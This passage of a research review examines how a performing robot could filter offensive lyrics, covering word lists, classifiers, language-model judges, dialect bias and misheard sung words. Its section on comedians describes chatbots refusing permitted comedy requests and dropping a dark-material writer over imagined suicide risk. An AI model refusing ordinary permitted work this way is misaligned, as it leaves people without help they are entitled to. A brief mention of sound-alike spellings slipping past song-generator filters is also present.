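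Another hand-made Korean list, taken from a public wiki, had a macro-averaged F1 of 61% on a different collection. Chen et al. also report an F1 of 88% when the scores for explicit and clean songs are weighted by the number of songs in each class. Only 3.7% of the songs were explicit, so a program that always answered "clean" would get a higher weighted score, about 94%. The two published scores imply an F1 of roughly 32% for the explicit songs.

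An Italian list did better. Rospocher tested a ready-made list of 500 offensive words on songs of which 6% were explicit and compared it with the best of six language models:

| Method | Macro-averaged F1 | Recall, explicit songs | Precision, explicit songs | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer "clean" | 48.4% | 0% | none flagged | 94.0% |
| Hand-made list | 74.3% | 69.5% | 42.4% | 92.5% |
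| Best language model | 81.9% | 61.1% | 71.3% | 96.2% |

The hand-made list made more mistakes than flagging no songs at all would have, but it caught more explicit songs than the best language model. More than half of the songs the list flagged weren't labelled explicit.

Comparing hand-made and learned lists by these scores is also a little unfair. Researchers test a learned list on the same kind of labels they used to make it, so it can benefit from record companies' habits and from differences between genres. People who write lists of offensive words by hand have a different aim. Shimon's list contains words that the robot shouldn't say, while the learned English list, which is almost the same length, contains words that help to predict a label, so a venue that used it would block "homie" and allow "shit".

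### When a list is the right tool

A list is best at stopping particular words. If a slur is on the list and appears in the text in a spelling that the matcher recognises, the matcher blocks it every time. A classifier that catches 99% of such lines would still let one in a hundred through, and nobody could say in advance which one. Most venues probably have a few words that they can't allow under any circumstances, and for those words a list is more reliable than any of the classifiers tested here. (The audience may still hear one of them if the robot sings a harmless word that sounds the same.)

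A hand-made list also needs no training, while Rospocher needed an average of 165 minutes on a graphics processor to train each language model for the task. The manager of a venue can read all 28 or 32 words before the show and add another during the interval. If the robot falls silent or repeats a safe line, the operator can see which word caused it. Deezer's researchers chose keywords for their audio detector partly because they wanted decisions that people could trace, and they suggest using the program to show a human reviewer where in a song the keywords occur.

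Lists work particularly well for swearing. In *Assessing Fine-Grained Explicitness of Song Lyrics*, a simple neural network had a macro-averaged F1 of 91% for strong language, close to the 93% of a more advanced language model. For the other four kinds of explicit content, including violence and discriminatory language, the simple network scored between 48% and 60% and the language model between 75% and 89%. Neither model was a blocklist, but the results suggest that single words are enough to identify most swearing but much less of the other explicit content.

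A list can also back up a classifier. In Rospocher's test, the three classifiers he examined most closely all missed the same 100 explicit songs, 21 of which contained a word on the hand-made list. Blocking any song that either the classifier or the list flagged would have caught those 21, but it would also have raised more false alarms. The list would have missed the other 79, which contained no listed word.

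### From song labels to a live show

Even a high score at predicting explicit labels wouldn't prove that a filter is safe for a performance, because the labels leave out a lot that an audience might object to. Sticco (2026), in *Towards an LLM-based method for quantifying the sexual content in song lyrics*, had a language model rate 1,259 reggaeton songs, and it found some explicit sexual content in 623 of them. Only 167 of those, or 26.8%, had Spotify's explicit flag, so a filter that predicted the flag perfectly would have let through the other 456. The real number of missed songs may be smaller, because the model will have made mistakes and Sticco counted even slight sexual content.

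Labelling a song as explicit is also easier than removing every swear word from it on stage, because a list has to match only one swear word to label the song correctly. Suppose a song contains ten swear words and the list has a 30% chance of matching each of them. The chance that it matches at least one, and so labels the song correctly, is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%. But if a robot generated the same lyrics on stage, a filter using that list would let about seven of the ten words through. None of these tests measured how many offensive lines a list misses within a song.

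F1 scores also don't reflect how offensive a missed word is. Missing a song with one "damn" lowers the score as much as missing a song full of slurs. A venue would want to count those mistakes separately, and it would probably accept no misses for slurs.

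## Offensive meaning that depends on context

A venue can ban every slur it knows and still end up with a robot threatening somebody on stage in everyday words. The opposite also happens, when a list blocks a song by someone complaining about an insult. These made-up lines show both:

| Kind of line | Example | What a word list does |
|---|---|---|
| Innuendo | She called me round to fix the sink and I stayed until Tuesday | Lets it through, because the sex is only implied |
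| Slang | He keeps a piece beneath the driver's seat | Lets it through, unless the list bans "piece" and with it every piece of cake |
| Threat | I know which bus your little sister takes | Lets it through |
| Quotation | They painted "get out, scum" across our door | Blocks it if the list contains "scum", although the singer is the victim |
| Satire | I'm no snob, but scum like you should use the other door | Blocks it, although the song mocks the snob |
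| Protest | You sold the river, now you can go to hell | Blocks it if the list contains "hell" |

Reclaimed slurs belong with the false alarms. These are insults that members of the insulted group have adopted for themselves, such as "queer".

In some songs, most of the offensive material contains no swearing. Kaur, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *The Punjabi Geet Toxicity Dataset (PGT-FG)*, had four native speakers label 2,396 half-minute segments of Punjabi songs. They marked 705 as toxic. Of these, 539 involved violence and only 62 contained profanity, so a filter that recognised nothing but swearing would miss 91% of them. (The team chose some songs for themes such as violence and drugs, so Punjabi music as a whole is milder than this. The annotators also watched the videos, and a gun on screen may have influenced them.)

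Most of the toxic segments stated the harm directly, so a longer list with words for guns and killing would catch many of them but also flag plenty of harmless lines. But in 106 segments, the harmful meaning came only from metaphor, context or cultural references. Checking for an angry mood wouldn't help either, because 70% of the toxic segments had a positive mood.

### How a classifier uses the surrounding words

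A weighted word list scores a word the same way in every line. If "killed" has a weight of 2, it adds 2 to the scores of both "he killed the guard" and "he killed the lights".

BERT, the language model that did about as well as a 32-word list at predicting explicit labels, can treat the two lines differently. It represents each word as a list of numbers and uses a calculation called attention to adjust those numbers according to the other words. For "killed", it first calculates how relevant each word in the line is, then turns the results into shares that add up to 100%:

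share of a word = e^(its relevance) ÷ sum of e^(relevance) over all the words

Suppose the relevance is 2 for "lights", 1 for "killed", and 0 for "he" and "the". The shares are 61% for "lights", 22% for "killed" and about 8% for each of the others. BERT mixes the words' numbers in these proportions to get new numbers for "killed". If the line ends in "guard" instead, 61% of the mixture comes from "guard", so "killed" gets different numbers. After several rounds of mixing, a final step converts the numbers into a probability that the text is offensive. Researchers train the classifier on texts that people have labelled, so that it gives offensive texts a high probability.

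Attention gives a classifier access to context, but its ratings may still depend heavily on single words. In *Positive and Risky Message Assessment for Music Products*, Zhang, Shafaei and colleagues (2023) trained a classifier to rate albums and singles as low, medium or high for violence, sex and substance use. They deleted lines one at a time from a passage of The Weeknd's "Heartless". Without the line containing "drunk", the rating for substance use fell from high to low. The drop is reasonable because no other line in the passage mentions drinking, but a word list would have produced the same change.

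The classifier did worse on Fergie's "Labels or Love", a song about shopping. It rated the song medium for both sex and substance use, while the experts had rated it low for both. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the words "sexy", "kiss" and "bag" caused the errors.

Reclaimed slurs are harder for classifiers to judge than ordinary swearing. HateCheck, a published set of test sentences, includes pairs such as "We fought hard for queer rights" and "That's only natural for a queer like you." In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) recount that four older classifiers correctly judged only about 18% to 40% of the harmless reclaimed slurs in HateCheck, but almost all of the harmless swearing. Sabadin and colleagues think this is because the training texts contained many harmless swear words and few reclaimed slurs. If so, the classifiers had learned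 which words usually appear around each word, which is a limited kind of context.

Newer systems haven't solved this problem. Sabadin and colleagues tested five systems, from a word list to two current models built for content moderation, in eleven languages. They measured how reliably each system scored harmful sentences above harmless ones with similar wording, and compared this with the accuracy of individual native speakers. The systems did worse than the speakers in 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language. More capable systems did better in nine of the languages but stayed close to chance in Arabic and in Hindi written with Roman letters. Shimon's cancelled tour included Saudi Arabia, where a filter that worked well in English could have been nearly useless for Arabic lyrics.

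### Using a language model as a judge

A developer can give a general-purpose language model the lyrics and written rules and ask it for a rating, instead of training a classifier. The rules can describe meanings as well as words. A venue might tell the model to allow an insult that the singer quotes to condemn it, and to block threats even if they sound like jokes.

In a rap battle, the filter also needs the human's last few lines as input. "See you after the show" is friendly after a compliment but menacing after "I'll break your jaw". A filter that receives only the robot's line can't distinguish the two meanings, however well it handles language.

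If the extra check takes a second, the robot has time for only one to three tries at its next line while it raps the current one, instead of five to ten with a fast filter.

Sticco used GPT-5.1 to rate reggaeton songs, and the ratings showed how much Spotify's explicit tag leaves out. The model's instructions defined nine themes and gave examples for each score from 0 (absent) to 4 (dominant). Sticco scored about ten songs by hand and reworded the instructions wherever the model's scores differed, until the two sets matched. Sticco then tried the instructions on five new songs.

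With only five songs, the true rate of disagreement could be as high as 45%, at the 95% confidence level, even if the model had agreed with Sticco about a theme in all of them. A venue could use the same procedure but would need to test it on many more lyrics, especially if the judge had to rate single lines.

Sticco also had the model write a short reason for each of its two sexual scores, which made the disagreements easier to investigate. A stage operator could use such reasons to find out why a line failed. However, different models, or different versions of one model, can give the same lyrics noticeably different scores. The name "GPT-5.1" doesn't refer to a fixed version, so the provider could change the model between the rehearsal and the show.

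Researchers have mostly used language models to analyse large collections of songs. *Language models for longitudinal analysis of abusive content in Billboard Music Charts* (Chandra, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) traces abusive content through seven decades of American hits. A model that is slightly too strict does little harm in such work, because the trend stays the same if the model is equally strict about every decade. That strictness matters more in a live filter, which has to judge each individual line correctly.

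General-purpose models did poorly in the first tests on lyrics. When Zhang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rate singles, its best macro-averaged F1 was 47.5%. Their own trained classifier scored 57.9%, though on a collection that also included albums. GPT-3.5 tended to rate violence and sex too low, which is riskier for a live show than rating them too high. Giving it detailed definitions of each category barely helped. GPT-3.5 is far behind current models, so these scores are mostly of historical interest.

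Newer models agree with people fairly well on related tasks. *A Dataset for Misogyny Detection in Polish Social Media* (2026) compares labels from GPT and Grok with an expert's labels for 100 comments and reports moderate to substantial agreement. Both models did better when misogyny and gender stereotyping counted as a single category, so some of their errors came from confusing the two. A stage filter would probably block both, so that confusion would not matter. Written comments are usually plainer than lyrics, however.

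### A model trained on reggaeton and trap

The most direct recent test of detecting innuendo is a February 2026 experiment with Spanish-language reggaeton and trap, two genres full of sexual slang. In *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Automatic Detection of Sexually Explicit Content*, Zamacola Sánchez de Lamadrid and Garrido-Merchán (2026) trained a GPT model on 100 songs, half of which an expert had labelled sexually explicit. The expert also listed the phrases that made each of those songs explicit. One was "Que yo me sé tus poses favoritas" (roughly "I know your favourite positions"), which contains only ordinary words. Another used "bellaqueo", which is slang for sexual behaviour and would be missing from most general word lists.

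They first tested the model on 30 new songs, 15 explicit and 15 not, then gave it feedback on its errors and tested it on another 30. After the feedback, the model had an accuracy of 87% and a precision of 100%. These two figures are enough to work out the recall:

1. An accuracy of 87% on 30 songs means 26 correct decisions.
2. A precision of 100% means no false alarms, so all 15 harmless songs were among the 26.
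3. The other 11 correct decisions were explicit songs, and 11 of 15 is 73%.

The model therefore missed four explicit songs out of 15. Before the feedback, it had missed three and wrongly flagged two harmless songs:

| | Before feedback | After feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit songs caught | 12 of 15 | 11 of 15 |
| Harmless songs wrongly flagged | 2 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Accuracy | 83% | 87% |
| Precision | 86% | 100% |
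| Recall | 80% | 73% |
| F1, explicit songs | 83% | 85% |

The feedback seems to have made the model more cautious about calling a song explicit, without making it much better overall. This is uncertain because the two tests used different songs, and a change of one or two songs could be luck. The model's recall was 73% on only 15 explicit songs, so its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 48% to 89%. It raised no false alarms on 15 harmless songs, but its true false-alarm rate could still be nearly one in five.

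Before the feedback, the model missed three songs, all of which used sexual innuendo and slang. Catching such songs is the main reason to use a language model instead of a word list, so these misses matter more than the average score.

Zamacola Sánchez de Lamadrid and Garrido-Merchán also compared their model with the standard ChatGPT on 50 other songs. Their model agreed with the expert on 59.2% of them and ChatGPT on 55.1%. These percentages match 29 and 27 songs out of 49, so the gap is two songs, and one song seems to be missing from the count. They report an advantage of about 14 percentage points, but that is the difference between their model's agreement rate (59.2%) and ChatGPT's disagreement rate (44.9%).

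With 49 songs, neither model clearly did better than a coin toss, which would agree with the expert about half the time. This is hard to reconcile with the 87% on the other test. The 50 songs may have been harder, or the expert may have judged them differently, since a single person made all the labels. The researchers conclude that trained language models beat word lists, but they didn't run a word list on any of these songs. Their results show that a model can learn some sexual slang from 100 songs, but not whether the training was worth the effort.

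### Grading songs by type and severity

A yes-or-no answer is of limited use to a venue that allows swearing but not threats. If the judge rates each kind of content separately, the operator can set a limit for each. A late-night bar might allow sexual content up to 3 on Sticco's scale, while a school might set every limit at 0.

Sticco scored suggestive and explicit sexual content separately. Explicit lyrics name sexual acts or body parts, in polite or rude words, while suggestive lyrics only evoke them. On a scale from 0 to 1, the songs averaged 0.45 for suggestiveness and 0.27 for explicitness. The two scores were only moderately correlated (0.47, where 1 is a perfect correlation), so a filter that checked only for explicit content could let through many songs that are mostly innuendo. Whether that matters depends on the audience, since parents will understand innuendo that their young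 children may not.

Categories also need careful definitions. *Assessing Fine-Grained Explicitness of Song Lyrics* excludes figures of speech such as "my heart is bleeding" from its violence category. But its example for substance abuse is "Alcohol" by the Kinks, in which a man laments becoming a slave to drink, so that category includes songs about drinking regardless of their attitude to it. A parent might want to know that a song is about drinking, but a venue that objects only to songs glorifying it would need a different definition.

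Kaur and colleagues graded severity partly by the attitude expressed toward harmful behaviour. A brief mention of harmful behaviour is mild, sustained glorification is moderate, and incitement or graphic violence is severe. They rated 112 of the 705 toxic segments mild, 357 moderate and 236 severe.

People agree less about such grades than about swearing. Researchers often measure agreement with a statistic called kappa, which allows for the agreement that would occur by chance:

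kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If two people agree about 90% of lines and would have agreed about 80% by chance, kappa is 0.1 ÷ 0.2, or 0.5. Perfect agreement gives 1. For 158 segments that all four annotators labelled, Kaur and colleagues report these values:

| What the annotators judged | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Profanity | 0.84 |
| Drug references | 0.75 |
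| Violence | 0.64 |
| Severity | 0.57 |
| Gang references | 0.50 |

When people disagree this much about gang references, no filter can satisfy all of them. A high score against one person's labels may only show that the filter has learned that person's taste. Kaur and colleagues labeled a segment toxic when the vote was tied, and a stage show could sensibly do the same.

### Bias against dialects and genres

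A judge's mistakes can affect some speakers more than others. Sabadin and colleagues recount a 2019 study by Sap and colleagues, which found that classifiers trained on widely used hate-speech collections were up to twice as likely to label tweets as offensive if they were in African American English. Part of the bias came from the people who had labelled the training texts. Annotators were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive when the researchers told them its likely dialect.

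The problem persists in newer tests. *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) tested toxic-bert, a model in the Detoxify package, which several developers have used to clean training data. On average, the model's toxicity scores were 1.8 times as high for African American English as for standard American English, and its scores for hatred of a group were 8.8 times as high. Suppose a harmless line scores 0.30 in standard English and 1.8 times as much, 0.54, in African American English. A filter that blocks everything above 0.50 would block only the second version. Ghimire considers the cut-off more worrying than the scores because a person chooses it and it looks neutral.

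This bias would affect rap most, since much of it uses African American English. The word list that C4's developers used also removed far more text in that dialect. A filter on Shimon could reject harmless lines because they sound like rap, and the replacements would sound less like it.

People also judge the same words more harshly when they believe them to be rap. In *Bad Rap for Rap* (1996), the psychologist Carrie Fried had people read a passage of violent lyrics labelled as rap, country or folk. They found it more objectionable, and were more in favour of regulating it, when it was labelled as rap. Dunbar, Kubrin and Scurich repeated the comparison with the same passage and with other lyrics in *The Threatening Nature of "Rap" Music* (2016). Again, people rated identical words as more offensive and more literal when they were labelled as rap rather than country.

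The belief that rap is literal especially affects how people interpret threats. Listeners may take a shooting in a country song as a story but the same shooting in a rap song as a confession. If annotators interpret lyrics this way, a classifier trained on their labels would probably learn the same distinction.

A developer can test a language-model judge the way Fried tested people, by giving it the same few hundred lines labelled once as rap and once as country. Any average difference in the scores must come from the label. Leaving the genre out of the instructions would remove the label's effect, but slang and dialect would still reveal that the lyrics are rap.

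Differences between genres also depend on the detector. Heijne (2024), in *Recommending Appropriate Lyrics to Youngsters*, ran a word list and three classifiers on 37,993 songs. The list matched 88% of the rap songs and 27% of the rock songs, and a general profanity classifier gave half of the rap songs at least a 99.55% probability of being profane. But a hate-speech classifier rated rock highest, with an average of 0.46, while the typical song in each of the other genres scored between 0.35 and 0.37. Heijne didn't have people check these scores, so rock may contain more hatred than its vocabulary suggests, or the classifier may have misclassified its imagery. Either way, it is too simple for a filter to treat rap as the more offensive genre.

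### What comedians said about moderation

Filters can also suppress the work of people who use offensive language for a purpose. For *A Robot Walks into a Bar* (2024), Mirowski, Mathewson and colleagues held workshops with 20 professional comedians, ten at the Edinburgh Festival Fringe in August 2023 and ten online. The comedians spent about 45 minutes writing material with ChatGPT or Google's Bard, filled in questionnaires and discussed the experience in groups.

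Many comedians said that the models' built-in moderation suppressed minority viewpoints. One asked for a comic monologue about Asian women and got a statement about maintaining a respectful and inclusive environment instead. Another asked for a monologue from the perspective of a white man and got one. A third couldn't use the term "white supremacy" and had to find another way to describe it. A comedian who writes dark material said that the model had treated the material as a sign of suicidal thoughts and stopped helping.

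Most participants also found the models bad at comedy. One compared the results to "cruise ship comedy material from the 1950s, but a bit less racist."

Mirowski and colleagues distinguish harmful speech from offensive language that people use to resist or mock those with power, which comedians call "punching up". A satirical song can do this by having a snob insult someone. It is often impossible to tell the two apart from the words alone, because the difference depends on who is performing, for whom and where. One comedian said that jokes that work in India wouldn't necessarily work in Britain, and another made the same point about American cities.

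The study is limited evidence about song filters. All 20 participants already used AI in their work, and the study didn't measure how often the models wrongly refused a request. It also examined 2023 models that were trained to refuse some requests, whereas a song filter would check each line separately. Still, the participants' complaints fit the test results for reclaimed slurs and dialect. Filters seem to do worst with the language of the people insulted most often.

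### Why a venue may still prefer false alarms

Several of the comedians argued that writers should moderate the output themselves. A comedian who gets an offensive joke from a model can cut it before the show, so an uncensored model does little harm. But a robot that improvises on stage has nobody to cut its lines, so the audience hears whatever the filter lets through. A venue can therefore accept the comedians' criticism and still want a strict filter.

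How strict it should be depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose a classifier gives a probability p that a line is offensive, and the probability is accurate. Blocking the line risks a false alarm, with an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, where F is the cost of a false alarm. Letting it through risks a miss, with an expected cost of p × M, where M is the cost of a miss. Blocking is the better choice when

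p > F ÷ (F + M)

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the venue should block any line with more than a 1% chance of being offensive. Zamacola Sánchez de Lamadrid and Garrido-Merchán argue that false alarms usually do more damage than misses for song services. A wrongly flagged song can lose listeners and harm the artist's reputation, while human reviewers and user reports can still catch a miss. If a false alarm is twice as bad as a miss, the service should flag only songs with more than a 67% chance of being offensive. The venue and the service could reasonably use the same classifier with these different thresholds.

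The calculation assumes that every false alarm does equal harm. Losing one line barely affects a performance, but the losses add up if they fall mostly on one dialect. Suppose half of a robot's harmless lines are in African American English, and a strict filter blocks 40% of those and 10% of the rest. Of every 100 harmless lines, 30 in African American English and 45 others pass. The filter has reduced the dialect's share of the harmless lines from 50% to 40%, even though nobody intended this. A venue that chooses a strict filter should therefore count false alarms separately for each dialect, using harmless lines that speakers of that dialect have checked.

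The case for strict filtering is strongest for reclaimed slurs. Whether an audience accepts one usually depends on whether the performer belongs to the group it insults. A robot doesn't belong to any such group, so a line that would be affectionate from a rapper who does may be offensive from the robot, even if a classifier recognises how people normally use the word.

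## Puns, homophones and the difference between written and sung words

A judge that recognises every innuendo in written lyrics can still miss an offensive word that the audience hears when they are sung. Homophones, such as "dam" and "damn", sound alike but differ in spelling or meaning, so listeners can't tell them apart by ear. Singing makes this worse by changing vowels and blurring the boundaries between words.

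### Why people mishear lyrics

Speech has few silences between words, so listeners work out the boundaries from rhythm, stress and sense, and sometimes get them wrong. According to CreatePsy's *Darling, they’re playing our song … I think!* (2017), someone once heard the ballad line "laid him on the green" as "Lady Mondegreen", and people have called misheard lyrics mondegreens since 1954. The misheard version keeps most of the sounds but changes where the words begin and end.

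In *Comparison of Word Intelligibility in Spoken and Sung Phrases*, Collister and Huron (2008) had 20 people listen to three trained vocalists speak and sing words. The listeners misheard roughly a quarter of the sung words, about seven times as many as the spoken ones, even though the singers had no accompaniment. Three-quarters of the errors in individual sounds involved consonants, but vowels shifted too, so "beat" could sound like "bet". The test was harder than most songs because the surrounding sentence gave no clue to the word, and the melodies were classical. Rap is closer to speech, so audiences probably mishear less of it.

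*Making myself understood* (Fine and Ginsborg, 2014) reviews why sung words can be hard to understand. Vowels become harder to tell apart on high notes, and singers deliberately alter some of them to keep the melody smooth. Stretching one syllable over several notes makes it harder to hear where words begin and end, and the band can drown out the voice. A melody can also put a strong beat on a syllable that would be weak in speech. Any of these could make a harmless written word sound rude.

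### Harmless in one language and offensive in another

Malta's entry for the 2025 Eurovision Song Contest was originally called "Kant", the Maltese word for singing, which sounds like an English obscenity for a woman's genitals. In the chorus, Miriana Conte sang "serving kant", which sounds like a queer slang phrase for doing something with fierce confidence. The pun was clearly intentional, according to *Malta's Eurovision entry rewrites song after 'C-word' controversy* (Farrant, 2025). An English blocklist would have missed the word because it is spelled differently from the obscenity, and a Maltese blocklist would have missed it because it is inoffensive in Maltese.

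The human reviewers also changed their minds. The European Broadcasting Union, which runs the contest, first accepted the song in full and then ordered Malta to remove the word, according to ESCXTRA's *EBU orders Malta to remove the word “Kant” from its entry* (2025). Conte had less than a week to submit a new version. She renamed the song "Serving" and replaced the word with silence. As with a bleep, people still filled in the missing word. One fan quoted by Farrant could still hear it "in my brain", and another suggested that the audience could now sing it.

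Other cases involve no pun. In Korean, "naega" means "I" and "niga" means "you", but some English speakers hear them as a racial slur. The South Korean group BTS replaced both words when they sang "Fake Love" at an American awards show in 2018. SBS Star's *The Story Behind BTS' Comeback Stage & Changed Lyrics* (2018) lists the substitutions, which include "yeogi" ("here") for "naega" and "gyeolguk" ("in the end") for "niga". According to Soompi's *BTS's RM Explains Change Of 'Fake Love' Lyrics*, group member RM said that many people were hearing the song for the first time and might mistake those parts for English.

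According to NextShark's *Korean words are being mistaken for racial slurs* (2022), the record label also cut the words from the version for American radio. Four years later, listeners made the same mistake with "Darari", a song by the group Treasure. A Japanese woman who had mimed to it on TikTok apologised after commenters accused her of saying the slur.

A common Mandarin filler word, "nèi ge" ("that"), causes the same confusion. Greg Patton, a business professor at the University of Southern California, used it as an example in an online class in August 2020. Black students complained that it sounded like a slur, and by early September he was no longer teaching the course, as the Los Angeles Times' *Controversy over USC professor’s use of Chinese word* (2020) reports. Many people in Hong Kong, Taiwan and mainland China reacted with disbelief, according to a CNN report quoted in Language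 Log's *“That, that, that…”, part 3*. A robot on an international tour would therefore need to check for lyrics that sound offensive in each audience's languages, as well as in the one it sings in.

English words can also sound like an insult in another language, which a list of offensive English words would miss. In "I Got It", the K-pop rapper Han pronounces the title with a Korean accent, so that it sounds like "agari", a harsh way to tell someone to shut up. Reed College's *HAN "I GOT IT"* describes such wordplay as a common way for K-pop lyricists to avoid explicit language.

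### Matching by pronunciation

A filter can compare sounds instead of letters. It needs a pronouncing dictionary, which gives the phonemes (separate sounds) of each word. Suppose the blocklist contains "crap" and the robot has written "You like rapping":

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Look up each word in the line | Y-OO / L-IGH-K / R-A-P-I-NG |
| Join the words together | Y-OO-L-IGH-K-R-A-P-I-NG |
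| Look up the listed word | K-R-A-P |
| Search for it in the line | Found, so the line fails |

The match starts at the end of "like" and continues into "rapping". The filter has to join words because listeners can hear the boundaries in different places, but here that produces a false alarm, which is particularly awkward for a rapping robot. "Black rapper" and "quick rap" would cause false alarms too. This is the Scunthorpe problem again, this time across the spaces between words.

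Matching by sound catches "krap" if the program can guess the pronunciation of a word that isn't in the dictionary. *Bob's Confetti* (2025), a study of memorised songs, reports that sound-alike wording has got past text filters on song generators, so matching by spelling can fail in practice.

By a rough calculation, the filter would wrongly block about 1% of lines, which a live show could easily tolerate. Suppose a line has 25 phonemes and the list has 28 words of three phonemes each. A match could start at any of 23 places, so the filter makes 23 × 28 = 644 comparisons. If English had 39 equally common phonemes, each comparison would have a 1 in 39³ chance of matching, or about 1 in 59,000. Dividing 644 by 59,000 gives about 1%.

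Exact matching misses words whose vowels have shifted in singing. Suppose the filter also counts a match when any one of a listed word's three phonemes is different. Each listed word then has 1 + 3 × 38, or 115, matching forms, and the average number of accidental matches per line rises from 0.011 to 1.25. The filter would block about 70% of harmless lines, so an eight-line verse would take about 28 tries at individual lines. With listed words of four phonemes, the same tolerance would block only about 4% of harmless lines, so loose matching is much safer for long words than for short ones. The true rates would differ because real English favours some sounds and combinations.

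A better filter would check only for mishearings that people are likely to make. Tang and Nevins (2014) describe a model that Hirjee and Brown built from 20,788 misheard lyrics submitted to websites. The model estimates how often listeners confuse each pair of phonemes. In searches for the right song from a misheard line, it found up to 8% more correct lyrics than methods such as counting the phonemes that differ. The gain is modest, but a filter could use the same estimates to decide which mishearings to check for.

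The filter also needs the right pronunciation. A pronunciation dictionary based on one accent will be wrong for a voice with another, and an English dictionary won't contain "naega". If a synthesiser converts the lyrics into phonemes before singing them, the filter could check the phonemes instead. A model that generates sung audio directly may not have this step, in which case somebody has to check the sound itself.

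### Listening for listed words

Vaglio and colleagues built Deezer's audio detector for recordings whose lyrics the company doesn't have. It works in five steps:

1. A program called Spleeter separates the voice from the music.
2. The detector cuts the vocal track into equal pieces and measures how strong each range of pitches is at each moment.
3. A neural network trained on more than 4,000 songs estimates the probability of each letter at each moment.
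4. A keyword spotter uses these probabilities to calculate how likely each listed word is to occur.
5. A final classifier decides from the keyword scores whether the song is explicit.

The fourth step does not rely on a transcript, because the network's transcripts had a character error rate of 47%. This means that the number of wrong, missing and extra letters was nearly half the number of letters in the true lyrics. In one example, the network transcribed "to see we're over and i hate when" as "e se where over and i hae we". A blocklist would miss "hate" in that transcript, but the keyword spotter can still give the word a high score if "t" was nearly the most probable letter at the right moment.

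Balancing the training songs by genre matters even more for audio than for text, because a program that processes the whole recording could identify rap by its drums and use the genre to guess whether the lyrics are offensive. Deezer notes that music researchers call this kind of shortcut a "horse".

The detector reached an F1 of 67% on explicit songs, according to Deezer (2020). Labelling every song explicit would give the same score, but the detector did significantly better than a single neural network trained to classify songs directly from the audio.

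Searching the true lyrics for the keywords scored 73%, so recognizing every sung word correctly would have added only about six points. The other errors came from using keywords to decide whether a song was explicit, or from mistakes in the labels. Deezer concluded that even the version with the true lyrics was less accurate than humans, and that fully automating the labelling was unrealistic.

Stopping particular words on stage is a narrower task than predicting a label, so the 73% ceiling doesn't apply to it directly, but errors in recognizing sung words still matter. For three-quarters of the keywords, the keyword spotter had a better than 81% chance of scoring a recording that contained the word above one that didn't. That is much too low for a word that must never be heard.

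### Transcribing sung lyrics in 2025 and 2026

Speech recognisers have improved a great deal since 2020. Researchers usually measure them by word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + extra words) ÷ words actually sung

Alibaba's Qwen team (2026) tested how well several models transcribe whole English songs with backing music. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an error rate of 12.2%, Qwen's own model 14.6% and GPT-4o-Transcribe 30.7%. On clearly read English speech, Qwen's model had an error rate of 1.6%. Unaccompanied singing is much easier to transcribe than a full song. *VocalParse* (2026), which describes a model that transcribes both words and melody, reports error rates of 3.8% to 8.2% on three collections of unaccompanied singing.

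Syed, Meresman Higgs and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting Music Source Separation for Automatic Lyrics Transcription with Whisper*, measured how much the band matters. They gave Whisper, a widely used free recogniser, 39 English songs in three forms: the full recording, a voice that software had separated from it, and the original vocal track. They also compared single lines, which lasted about five seconds on average, with groups of lines lasting about 20:

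| Word error rate | Single lines | Groups of lines |
|---|---|---|
| Full recording | 28.6% | 23.6% |
| Separated voice | 25.4% | 20.0% |
| Original vocal track | 14.9% | 14.2% |

The separation software had trained on these same songs, so its results are probably better than they would be on new ones. On another collection, separating the voice barely changed the error rate for groups of lines.

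Having the original vocal track makes the biggest difference to how accurately a program can check sung words. A robot's operator has this track because a synthesiser produces the voice separately, so a program can check it before the band is mixed in. Without the accompaniment, checking one line at a time is also almost as accurate as checking several together, which suits a system that regenerates single lines.

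Backing vocals are a weak point even then. They made up 4.9% of the words in these songs, and Whisper left out about 60% of them when it transcribed groups of lines from the original vocal tracks. Developers train speech recognisers to ignore background voices, so they would probably miss a slur in the backing vocals.

The figures are worse for languages with less training data. *VietLyrics* (2025) reports error rates of 38% and 49% for two existing systems on Vietnamese songs. In *Automatic Lyric Transcription for Greek Songs* (2026), Frangiadaki, Damianos and colleagues reduced Whisper's error rate from 53.6% to 27.2% by training it first on Greek speech and then on Greek singing. Dialect also matters. *Towards Robust Speech Recognition for Jamaican Patois Music Transcription* (2025) found that standard versions of Whisper did worse on Patois than versions trained for it. It also describes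 an earlier system that transcribes Jamaican songs with Whisper and uses a language model to flag lewd lyrics, so Whisper's mistakes would carry over into the filter.

Frangiadaki and colleagues sorted 200 of their best model's errors by hand. About a quarter replaced a word with one that sounds similar, such as "money" for "pity", which differ by little more than a consonant in Greek. Nearly a quarter put word boundaries in the wrong place, often because the singer had stretched a syllable. Human listeners make both kinds of mistake, as when "laid him on the green" is heard as "Lady Mondegreen". Another 17% involved homophones or different spellings of the same sounds.

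Speed is no longer much of an obstacle. Qwen's smaller model transcribes two minutes of audio in about a second, so checking a three-second line before playing it should take a fraction of a second.

The operator can compare the transcript with the approved lyrics, but at an error rate of 15%, a 64-word verse would have about ten mistakes, so blocking every mismatch would stop nearly every verse. The program could instead block a line only when its transcript contains a listed word. This would catch a synthesiser that sang "crap" instead of "crab", unless the recogniser transcribed the word as "crab" because that made more sense in the line.

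### Swear words that nobody said

Speech recognisers can also add offensive words. *'Beach' to 'Bitch'* (Ramesh, KhudaBukhsh and Kumar, 2022) examined automatic transcripts from YouTube and Amazon for about 7,000 videos from 24 popular children's channels. One transcript turned "beach towel" into "bitch towel", and another described a toy crab as "crap".

The researchers picked 16 words that are unmistakably unsuitable for children. Nearly one video in ten had at least one of them in a transcript. Two people listened to 100 of these passages and found none of the words in the audio. Background music, children's voices, foreign accents, and songs and rhymes all seemed to contribute to the errors. Amazon's transcripts accounted for 813 of the counted cases and YouTube's for 57, so the choice of recogniser makes a big difference.

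Amazon's program also gives each word a confidence score, and many of the false swear words had high scores. An operator therefore couldn't remove these false alarms just by ignoring words with low scores.

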